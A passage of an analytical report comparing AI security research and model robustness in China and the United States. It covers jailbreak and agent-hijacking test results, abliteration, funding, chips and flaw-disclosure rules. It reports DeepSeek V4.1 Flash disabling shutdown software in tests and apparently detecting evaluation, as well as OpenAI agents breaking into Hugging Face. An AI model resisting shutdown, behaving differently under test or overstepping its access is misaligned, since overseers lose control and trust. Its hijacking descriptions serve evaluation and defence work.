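The most careful count of attack and defence papers comes from Youqian Zhang of Hong Kong Polytechnic University. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) classifies the works cited in 16 long review papers from leading security venues. Papers that mainly find or demonstrate a weakness count as attacks, and those that mainly prevent, detect or limit attacks count as defences. Excluding surveys, datasets and unclear cases left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

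Zhang then looked at 21 other surveys and could calculate a ratio for 15 of them. The average was 2.15 attacks per defence, which exaggerates the imbalance because a survey with five attacks per defence raises the average much more than one with five defences per attack lowers it. Adding up the papers in all 21 surveys gives about 878 on attacks and 557 on defences, or 1.6 to 1.

The ratio depends heavily on where researchers publish:

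| Type of conference | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| Computer security | USENIX Security 3.5, IEEE S&P 3.0, NDSS 2.3, ACM CCS 2.0 |
| Computer vision | ECCV 17.0, ICCV 10.0, CVPR 4.6 |
| General AI | ICLR 0.95, ICML 0.84, NeurIPS 0.82, AAAI 0.71 |

The figures for ECCV and ICCV probably come from a handful of papers each, but the four big security conferences all lean the same way. The results also depend on which reviews are included. Reviews of specific types of attack cite mostly attacks, and one on fooling image models without access to their internals cites 34 attacks for every defence. Reviews of guardrails or mathematically guaranteed robustness cite mostly defences.

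Zhang's explanation is that attacks and defences face different standards. An attack succeeds if it breaks one model under favourable conditions, and each new product gives researchers something else to break. A defence has to survive many attacks on many models without making the product slower or less useful, and a later paper may still show how to defeat it. A university laboratory can show that a system is vulnerable but usually can't afford to rebuild it.

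None of these reasons is specific to China, and Zhang makes no claim about countries. Attacks began to pull ahead of defences around 2016, a year before Chinese groups became prominent, so Chinese researchers did not start the imbalance. But they may have added to it, because the gap grew until about 2021, while China's output was rising fast.

Where Chinese researchers publish could also make them look more interested in attacks than they are. At the security conferences in Zhang's data, 68% of papers present attacks, compared with 53% at the AI conferences. Chinese groups do especially well at security conferences such as NDSS and in computer vision. They would therefore produce a high share of attack papers even if they were no more likely than other researchers at each conference to write about attacks.

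The direct evidence on Chinese work is limited, and it doesn't show a neglect of defence. Tsinghua's wins in 2017 included the defence part of the contest. Of the 13 papers in AI Safety in China's 2025 round-up, about six propose some form of protection and four mainly test for weaknesses. But a newsletter about safety would probably favour papers on protection, so this sample can't show whether Chinese research as a whole neglects defence.

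Published papers also leave out many defences that companies use, and Zhang thinks this may make the field look more focused on attacks than it is.

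## Do Chinese AI models resist attack as well as others?

In most published tests, attacks succeed more often against Chinese AI models than against the best American ones. A few companies account for much of the American advantage, however, and some other Western developers do no better than their Chinese rivals. Results also vary widely within China. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre (since renamed), found it easy to hijack agents running on DeepSeek's models. In July 2026 it tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and none of them worked.

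### What a test of a model measures

Attack tests appeal to people who compare countries because the tests show whether a finished model resists attack. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants.

That rate depends on the developer's effort as much as on the science available to it. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the time British testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. No country's research capacity changes that much in half a year, so a developer probably decided to spend more on safeguards.

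Developers can build those safeguards into a model's weights by training it to refuse, or they can run separate filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the trained refusals. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are not, so comparing the two countries' models partly means comparing open-weight models with closed ones.

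Some developers also have reasons to make their models refuse less. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on leading American models had blocked their requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A test that only counts refusals would have rated the American models safer in that case.

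### DeepSeek in 2025

Testers began trying to break DeepSeek's R1 model as soon as it drew wide attention in January 2025. Cisco, an American network company, reported that its jailbreaks succeeded 100% of the time, though it used only 50 harmful requests (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*). Jailbreaks also succeeded 96% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, and 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview.

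CAISI's evaluation that September was much larger. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, most of which measured skill instead of security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives two security results:

- Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.
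- With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The jailbreak figures, 94 and 8, also differ by a factor of about 12, so the two findings are easy to confuse. The famous "12 times" refers to hijacking, where the victim is usually the agent's own user, while the jailbreak result concerns people who want the model's help to harm someone else.

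### How the headline changes with the baseline

A statement like "12 times as likely" divides one success rate by another. Subtracting them instead gives the difference in percentage points, and the two can leave very different impressions. In one of CAISI's hijacking tasks, the attacker wanted the agent to send out two-factor login codes. DeepSeek's R1 tried to do so in 37% of tests and the American models in 4%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*:

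ratio = 37 ÷ 4 ≈ 9.3

difference = 37 − 4 = 33 percentage points

The ratio is very sensitive to the smaller number. If the American rate had been 2%, the ratio would have doubled to 18.5, but the difference would have risen only to 35 points. If the American rate is zero, the ratio is undefined. This happened in another task, in which attackers got agents running on V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of attempts but never succeeded with the leading American model, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

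The gap looks smaller when the same results are counted as attacks resisted. The American models protected the login codes 96% of the time and R1 63% of the time, so the American models were 1.5 times as likely to resist.

An attacker who can keep trying changes the comparison again. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the success rate of a single attempt. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which real ones are not, so the following figures are only an illustration:

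| Attempts | DeepSeek R1 | American models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 4% | 9.3 | 33 points |
| 10 | 99% | 34% | 3.0 | 65 points |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 98% | 1.0 | 2 points |

After ten attempts, the ratio between the two models' attack success rates has shrunk by two thirds, while the difference has nearly doubled. After a hundred, both models have failed. Nearly all the agents in Gray Swan's public contest also broke their rules within 100 attempts. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put the success rate against safeguards at about half when the attacker has ten attempts. If each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, an attack that works only 6.7% of the time on a single try would reach that rate.

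Better attacks have the same effect as more attempts. In an early experiment, NIST staff found that known attacks hijacked an agent running on one of Anthropic's models 11% of the time, while attacks they wrote for that model succeeded 81% of the time. If a rival model had been hijacked every time in both rounds, its rate would have been about nine times that of Anthropic's model in the first round and 1.2 times in the second, though neither model had changed.

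DeepSeek's models were clearly worse than American ones in 2025 on all of these measures. The size of the gap depends on which American models are in the comparison, how strong the attack is and how long the attacker keeps trying, so the figure of 12 times applies only to the test it came from.

### What CAISI tested later

CAISI has kept evaluating Chinese models, but two of the four evaluations that followed had nothing to do with resistance to attack:

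| Published | Model | Hijacking | Jailbreaks and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Not tested | Not tested |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | Not tested |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | No public attack worked | Mixed |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), with the British institute | Not tested | Safeguards didn't stop hacking tasks |

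The widely quoted finding that DeepSeek trails the American frontier by about eight months comes from the May evaluation of V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). That evaluation measured the model's capabilities in hacking, software engineering, science, reasoning and mathematics, but not how well it withstands attack.

GLM-5.2 received the fullest security test since 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed the model in a simulated office, where it worked with emails, calendar events and documents. The testers hid hijacking attempts in each of these three sources, aimed at four different malicious tasks. For each combination of source and task, they used a separate set of examples to choose the strongest of 31 public attacks, as a real attacker might, and then ran it. GLM-5.2 did not carry out the malicious task in any of the tests.

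CAISI then used a program that searches for new attacks fitted to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist for more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than closed American ones. This ranking is tentative because CAISI tested only one malicious task and one kind of hiding place for the attack, with five repetitions. Still, a model that resists every known attack but eventually fails against a tailored one is roughly where the American models were in NIST's early experiment. DeepSeek's models in 2025 were well behind that level.

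The results for misuse were less consistent. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them even when the testers applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when the testers gave it ten practical tasks in building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and stated no malicious purpose, it never refused, over as many as 300 steps. It seems to respond more to a stated motive than to the task. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

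*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focuses on how well Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, can hack. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over the network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

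Weak safeguards do less damage on a less capable model, because a jailbreak can't bring out a skill the model lacks. In 41 exploit tasks, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The protection that comes from limited skill disappears as Chinese models improve.

### Tests by Chinese organisations

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor runs the same tests on models from Chinese and foreign developers. Its first report, on the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers. One test, StrongReject, applied 31 jailbreak methods and scored each model out of 100, with higher scores for stronger safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that only 40% of the models scored above 80, and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 throughout.

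A Chinese tester ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, the same two companies CAISI used as its reference in its 2025 evaluation. The models that fell short included both American and Chinese ones. Comparing Chinese models with "American models" is misleading if the American side includes only those two companies.

The Monitor's report on the first quarter of 2026, published in May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. The index combines a model's dangerous abilities with the strength of its protections, so it can rise even as protections improve if the abilities grow faster.

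CAICT, the state institute that certifies AI products, has probably tested more Chinese models than anyone else, but its results are of little use for this comparison. As usual, it published most of its 2025 results without the models' names. Anonymous scores can show that the average Chinese product improved, but nobody can use them to compare a particular Chinese model with an American one or to repeat the test.

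Companies also choose whether to register for the 2026 round, so even the named results tend to come from products whose makers expected to do well.

Chinese law adds little pressure to do more. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview recommended by ChinAI that Chinese rules on frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

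In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, departed from the usual practice of leaving tested models unnamed. It ran 34 tests on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and published the failures. The model did better than DeepSeek's earlier V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, a rate that fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) also reports Fangcun's caution that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested. Most of this concerns safety more than security, since no attacker is involved.

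### A benchmark with both countries' models

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (January 2026) tested American and Chinese models with the same procedure. The Chinese models include Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8, and the American models include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The tests cover text, pictures and image generation. They use standard question sets and known jailbreaks, span 18 languages and check compliance with regulations.

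According to the project's page, *A Safety Report* (2026), GPT-5.2 had the highest average share of safe answers on standard text benchmarks, at 91.59%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 88.06%. Most models, regardless of country, did well on tests of refusing harmful requests.

Qwen3-VL's lowest score was 45% on BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes in a model's answers. The average weights every test equally, so in a set of five tests, scoring 45% instead of 95% on one would lower the average by ten points. A low "safety" average can therefore come from bias, which involves no attacker. Anyone comparing security should look at the jailbreak results separately.

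### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades developers on their safety practices as well as their models. For its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. The two areas most relevant here are "current harms", which includes scores on safety benchmarks and protection against retraining, and "risk assessment", which covers a company's tests for dangerous abilities and its use of outside testers.

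| Company | Base | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Britain and United States | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D−) | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D−) | F | C− |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 (F) | D− | F |
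| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

The five American companies, counting Google DeepMind as American, average 1.78, the three Chinese companies average 0.74, and Europe's best-known developer came last. The gap between the American and Chinese averages is about one point, half the gap between Anthropic and xAI.

Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta on current harms, the area closest to how models behave, but failed on risk assessment, which rewards companies for testing and publishing their findings. The panel wanted all three Chinese companies to publish a full safety framework, and thought their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership. Reviewers for the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had praised some practices that this regulation requires, such as labeling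 AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

The grades depend on the judgement of seven people, including Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, which probably lowered their marks on transparency. Evidence collection ended on June 3, before the release of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

### Who is testing, and why

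CAISI's work on Chinese models has a declared political purpose. The Trump administration instructed it to evaluate them in its AI Action Plan, and when the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". CAISI was more careful, calling the results preliminary, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder also suspects a political agenda in the evaluation of V4 Pro. CAISI's chart showed the gap in ability between American and Chinese models widening, while an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady.

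The security findings have better support than the chart, because testers with other interests got similar results. FAR.AI, an American non-profit research group, reports in its *Security Stress Test* that three attack methods requiring no special expertise succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Pro in 98% to 100% of attempts in every field it tried. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Concordia AI, another of these testers, had no reason to favour Claude and GPT. CAISI also published results that favour a Chinese company, reporting that GLM-5.2 withstood all the public hijacking attacks.

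National interest is more likely to affect what gets tested. CAISI has published far more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones, and a reader who sees only one side's failures will overestimate the gap even if every number is right.

### Downloaded weights and hosted services

CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, without the filters that a developer might add to its own service. In its security tests of GLM-5.2, it left the American models' filters on, as ordinary customers would find them, so the American products had an extra layer of protection.

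CAISI tested the models this way because this is how each kind reaches its users. A company that installs GLM-5.2 on its own computers gets no filters unless it adds them. But the result doesn't cover Z.ai's own website, and CAISI acknowledges that tests of the hosted services might come out differently. FAR.AI attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official service for software developers, and the safeguards still failed. DeepSeek's consumer chatbot, which needs the regulator's approval, may have stricter filters.

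The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* treats the gap as one between open and closed models. This fits Cisco's early result, in which Meta's open-weight Llama did nearly as badly as DeepSeek. But openness doesn't fully explain the gap, because GLM-5.2 is also open-weight and did much better than DeepSeek's models.

For any open-weight model, these tests also show only the minimum an attacker could achieve. Someone with the weights can remove the model's tendency to refuse, a procedure known as abliteration, and then doesn't need a jailbreak. Resistance to hijacking still matters, because a company that installs an agent for its own staff doesn't want to weaken it.

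### Old models and new ones

The DeepSeek models behind the "12 times" claim date from 2025, and the company has replaced them several times. Quoting the figure in late 2026 as a fact about Chinese AI is wrong because it describes one company's older models. It would be just as wrong to assume that newer models are safe, since almost every attack FAR.AI tried on V4 Pro, which came out in 2026, worked.

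CAISI measures the gap in ability in months, by finding which older American model a Chinese model matches. It gives no such figure for security, though one would be useful. If Chinese safeguards in 2026 were as good as American ones in 2025, the gap would look like a delay that investment could close. GLM-5.2's results are consistent with such a delay, but V4 Pro's are not.

### Politics inside a safety score

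China's standards for generative AI treat politically unacceptable output as a risk, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss a banned political subject can score higher on a Chinese safety test. CAISI counts the same behaviour as a defect. In its 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

The language of the test also matters. When CAISI put politically sensitive questions to Kimi K2 Thinking, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so a foreign company that tests only in English would see little of this.

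None of this affects the hijacking and jailbreak rates, which CAISI measured separately, but it does affect any overall "safety" score, Chinese or American. So a model could rise in one country's ranking and fall in the other's without becoming easier or harder to attack.

### What developers reveal

Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI had nothing to check its findings against. Colville found that many Chinese laboratories keep the details of their internal safety tests private. Z.ai did publish a list of software flaws that its next model, GLM-5.3, had discovered, and said all of them were already publicly known. It later took the list down and now says it will publish future findings through the state's vulnerability databases.

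Outside testers can make up for some of this secrecy with open-weight models, which they can examine without permission. Closed American models are harder to study without the developer's cooperation, but American companies reveal more about their own failures. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins by their own agents in 2026, although no comprehensive federal law required them to.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi in late 2026

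Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and held back the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. It spent about two weeks on safety evaluation and on strengthening the model's safeguards, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026), and published the weights on August 28. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives these scores from Z.ai's own description of the model:

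| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4 | 54.4 |

GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym than Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6), though it was still behind both at turning flaws into working attacks. Its ExploitBench score was more than double that of a model only two months older. Any reassurance that weak safeguards are found on less capable models will therefore be short-lived.

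The staged release was more cautious than earlier releases of open-weight models, but it can only partly limit misuse. Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control how people modify the model once they have the weights, according to Axios. The licence requires some large companies that sell access to GLM-5.3 to pass a safety review by Z.ai, but this doesn't stop a criminal from using a private copy. The delay probably did more to help defenders. Z.ai reported 2,436 flaws that the model had found in 269 software projects, and it offered open-source maintainers free help scanning their code. Attackers who later get the model can't use it to exploit flaws that have already been fixed.

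Moonshot acted later and differently. By the end of October, three months after the British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards let it attempt attacks, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for offensive hacking. Moonshot can enforce such limits on its own service, but it had planned to publish K3's weights by July 27, and a restriction added in October can't affect any copies downloaded before then.

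## What resources and access separate the two sides?

American and European groups have far more private money for independent AI safety work than Chinese groups. American developers have more computing power, and only they and a few approved testers can closely examine the leading closed models. China trains a very large number of AI researchers, who have strong open-weight models to work on. There are no reliable figures comparing public grants for AI security or the number of people working on it, so the size of those gaps is unknown. Since 2017, China has kept its hackers away from foreign contests and tightened control over what they publish, which hides some of their skill from outsiders.

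### Private money

The funding gap is easiest to see in philanthropy. In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated that Western donors give $250–600 million a year to AI safety. He expected the total to pass $1 billion within a year, once Anthropic and OpenAI had gone public and made their staff and founders richer. He wrote that independent groups in China have "basically no money". The Western estimate covers AI safety in general, so an unknown part of the money goes to work that involves no attacker.

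Corvino traces the difference to how charity works in each country:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Donations in 2023 | $21 billion | $557 billion |
| Share from companies | 77% | 7% |
| Share from individuals | 22% | 67% |
| Billionaires | 539 | 989 |
| Billionaires' total wealth | $2.2 trillion | $8.4 trillion |

American billionaires have nearly four times as much wealth as Chinese ones, but Americans give about 27 times as much, so a shortage of rich people explains only a small part of the gap. The source of the money also matters, because a single wealthy donor can back an odd idea for years without anyone's approval, and much early Western work on AI safety began that way. Companies supply most Chinese donations and tend to prefer causes the government already approves of. EconoTimes reports that scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan in 2023, just under 10% of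 total donations, and that nobody tracks AI safety separately within that category.

A rough calculation shows what China's giving could support. If Chinese donors gave AI safety the same fraction of their donations as Western donors do, and if all the Western money came from the United States, the yearly sum would be

$21 billion × ($250 million to $600 million) ÷ $557 billion ≈ $9 million to $23 million

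Even if Chinese donors were as enthusiastic about AI security research as Western donors, they would give only a small fraction as much. This estimate is slightly too high because it leaves out Western donors outside the United States.

Foreign donors can't easily make up the difference. Under a 2016 law, a foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee the system. Money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits got 80–90% of their funding from abroad before the law, but a few years after it got 80–90% from Chinese sources. A large increase in Western philanthropy would therefore probably widen the gap, even if the donors wanted to spend some of it in China.

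### Public and company money

Much less is known about public grants. China's National Natural Science Foundation funds relevant work under broader headings. Its *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), a call for proposals on "explainable and general" AI methods, lists poor robustness and poor interpretability among the basic problems of deep learning, and says the programme should help China take a leading position in international technological competition. A team working on resistance to adversarial examples could plausibly apply, but the call also covers approximation theory and the use of AI in science, so not all of its budget counts as security funding. American grants raise the same difficulty. Anyone who wants a total would have to sort thousands of awards by topic, as ETO does with papers.

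The public institutes' budgets are easier to find but misleading. Unlike the British and American institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association had no budget of its own in mid-2025. Yet China pays for testing through CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose safety work is one item in much larger budgets. Corvino sees this as a disadvantage, since safety competes with everything else the institution does.

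Companies are the biggest spenders on AI, and American companies spend more than Chinese ones. *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy by the American research institute RAND, puts private investment by firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance in the tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project alone had a planned cost of $100–500 billion. China's government adds state funds, including one of $8.2 billion for AI start-ups. None of these figures separates out security spending, so they show how much each side's developers could afford to spend on protecting their models, not how much they do spend.

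### People

Analysts usually count AI researchers by looking up where people with papers at a leading conference took their first degrees and where they work now. MacroPolo, then the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, did this for NeurIPS 2022. It found that 47% of the researchers had taken their first degrees in China and 18% in the United States. American institutions employed 42% of them. Chinese institutions employed 28%, up from 11% three years earlier.

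China therefore educates far more of these researchers than it employs, and the reverse is true of the United States. American AI security research probably depends partly on people who trained in China, but there is no comparable count for AI security itself, and researchers who study attacks may move between countries differently from other AI researchers.

The available counts for China cover groups related to AI security researchers. Concordia AI lists 28 key teams that work on frontier safety, but their sizes are unstated. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counts people who look for flaws in ordinary software. It covers 151 cybersecurity companies that supply software flaws to a database run by the Ministry of State Security. These companies employ at least 1,190 researchers for this purpose, about eight each, and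 send the ministry at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical.

That number is a minimum for one scheme and excludes universities. Still, this workforce matters for AI security now that models run as agents inside ordinary software. Someone who can find a flaw in a web server can also find one in a program that gives a language model access to files.

China seems to have fewer AI safety jobs than people able to do them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), American podcast host Nathan Labenz's report on a two-week visit in July, found no equivalent of the American non-profit sector. Professors and students on ordinary academic career tracks do the safety work. Corvino likewise found few openings outside underfunded doctorates. Researchers who attack systems for a living have better prospects, since security companies hire them.

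Tsinghua University opened an AI safety hub in Beijing during Labenz's visit. Speakers at the launch named two Western centres, Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, as their models. They plan to send students abroad and host foreign residents, and one founding board member is a European professor who is moving to Beijing. If the plan works, it will add places for independent researchers inside a university, where money and permission already exist.

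### Chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, and it also limits the equipment for making them. RAND concludes that these controls limit Chinese developers' computing power and force them to choose between improving their models now and preparing for longer sanctions. RAND also finds that China distributes its chips inefficiently. Security testing uses the same scarce chips.

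The controls have gaps, and Washington keeps trying to close them. A news list from the Hoover Institution cites a March 2026 Reuters report that Chinese universities with military links had bought servers containing restricted chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November the US Commerce Department acted against Chinese firms that use American chips in third countries' data centres. The same week, President Trump suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go on sale to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

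How much this hurts security research depends on the kind of work. Most research on image classifiers needs little hardware, because the models are small. Adversarial training is more expensive. For every batch of training images, the developer first runs an attack of k steps, each of which needs one calculation of the gradient, and then needs one more calculation to update the model:

cost compared with ordinary training ≈ k + 1

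Training a model against a seven-step attack takes about eight times as much compute as ordinary training. This is manageable for a small model, but few organisations anywhere could afford it for the full training of a leading language model.

Attacks that use a large model's internals also need a lot of computing power. A program that searches for a jailbreak string by trying 500 replacements at each of 500 steps has to run the model 250,000 times to produce one string. Some leading Chinese models have about a trillion parameters, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. A laboratory needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load such a model, and more to compute gradients. Hand-written jailbreaks and prompt injection need almost none of this hardware, since the attacker can send text to a model on someone else's server.

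Chip limits probably matter least for attacks on small image models, where Chinese groups have their longest record, and most for defences that developers train into the largest models.

### Open and closed models

Open-weight models ease part of this constraint. A researcher needs a model's weights to trace how it refuses a request or to delete dangerous knowledge from it. Training a comparable model from scratch would cost far more than a university can spend, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have published the weights of models they trained. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), from the Asia Society's China centre, describes open models as one way China works around its shortage of computing power.

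These models also make Chinese research more useful elsewhere. About 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face start from a Chinese base model, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. A derivative is a copy trained further for a new purpose. A weakness in the base model can survive that training, so a team that finds one in a popular Chinese model may have found a weakness shared by thousands of products.

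The weights of China's open models are just as available in Berkeley or Tübingen as in Beijing. Open models narrow the gap between universities and companies everywhere, and the only advantages they give Chinese groups over foreign academics are a shared language and easier contact with the developers.

Outsiders can send text to the leading American models and read the answers, but they can't compute gradients or inspect the models' internal activity. The developers' own staff can do both, and government testers in the United States and Britain get part of that access. A professor in California usually has no more access than a professor in Shanghai could get with a subscription, and subscriptions are harder to get in Shanghai because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China. So the advantage belongs to a few hundred or few thousand people inside certain American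 companies and to the testers they work with, not to American research as a whole.

Published descriptions of models are a poor substitute for access, and they are becoming less detailed. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a commentary by Fudan University on Stanford's 2026 AI Index.

There is disagreement over how long the gap in computing power will hold back Chinese developers. In a May 2026 report summarised by Fudan University, Anthropic argued that advanced chips remain essential for training the best models, but warned that Chinese laboratories could come within a few months of the American ones by using overseas data centres, loopholes in export controls and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Anthropic competes with those laboratories and would benefit from stricter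 controls, though RAND reached a similar view of the chips.

### China's rule on reporting flaws

On July 12, 2021, China's industry ministry, internet regulator and Ministry of Public Security issued rules on security flaws in "network products" (Duan and Xie, 2021), a category that includes most software and connected devices. The rules give vendors two days to report flaws to the industry ministry, encourage companies to reward people who find them, and forbid anyone to collect, sell or publish information about flaws illegally, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. The two-day duty still applied when Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) described the law.

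Cary and Del Rosso traced what happens to a report of a software flaw. Researchers can't publish before a patch exists unless the vendor and the ministry agree, so they tell the vendor, which must tell the ministry. The ministry passes the information to the police and to CNCERT, which runs its own database. Those with access to that database include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security and a company with ties to the Chinese military's hacking. Cary and Del Rosso conclude that the intelligence services can now learn of flaws before anyone has fixed them, and may use them in attacks.

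The reporting duty is less clear for an individual researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's product. In 2021 regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud after the company failed to report a flaw in Log4j, widely used software that Alibaba did not make. Cary and Del Rosso take this as a sign that the duty extends beyond a company's own code.

The American system relies on voluntary reports, so the same discovery is documented differently in the two countries. An American who finds a flaw in an AI coding tool can publish a detailed account with working attack code after the vendor has had time to respond, but a Chinese researcher is not allowed to publish the attack code. CNCERT's database also published fewer flaws after the rules took effect, and its reports on industrial control systems almost stopped in 2022, probably because it was waiting for patches. A count of published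 flaws will therefore understate what Chinese researchers have found.

American policy also reduced the flow of information. The Atlantic Council's earlier study found that Chinese companies reported far fewer flaws after Washington put them on the Entity List, which restricts American firms' dealings with them. The drop came before the Chinese rules existed.

### Hacking contests

At hacking contests, teams break into well-known products using flaws that nobody has reported, and the organiser pays them and informs the vendor. Chinese teams dominated the leading contests for at least a decade, according to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022). That ended abruptly in 2018, when China blocked its researchers from competing abroad. Cary and Del Rosso date the ban to 2017 and attribute it to the Ministry of Public Security. Both dates could be right if the order came late in 2017 and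 first affected contests the following spring.

Two Chinese security companies were fairly open about the reasons. The head of Qihoo 360 said in 2017 that flaws were "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". Beijing Chaitin told a newspaper it would put reporting flaws to the Ministry of State Security's database ahead of competing abroad.

Pwn2Own, one of the best-known contests, added an AI category in Berlin in 2025. At the 2026 event, researchers revealed 47 new flaws over three days and won $1,298,250, according to the organiser's results, which Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, reported. The highest scores were:

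| Team | Points | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| DEVCORE | 50.5 | $505,000 |
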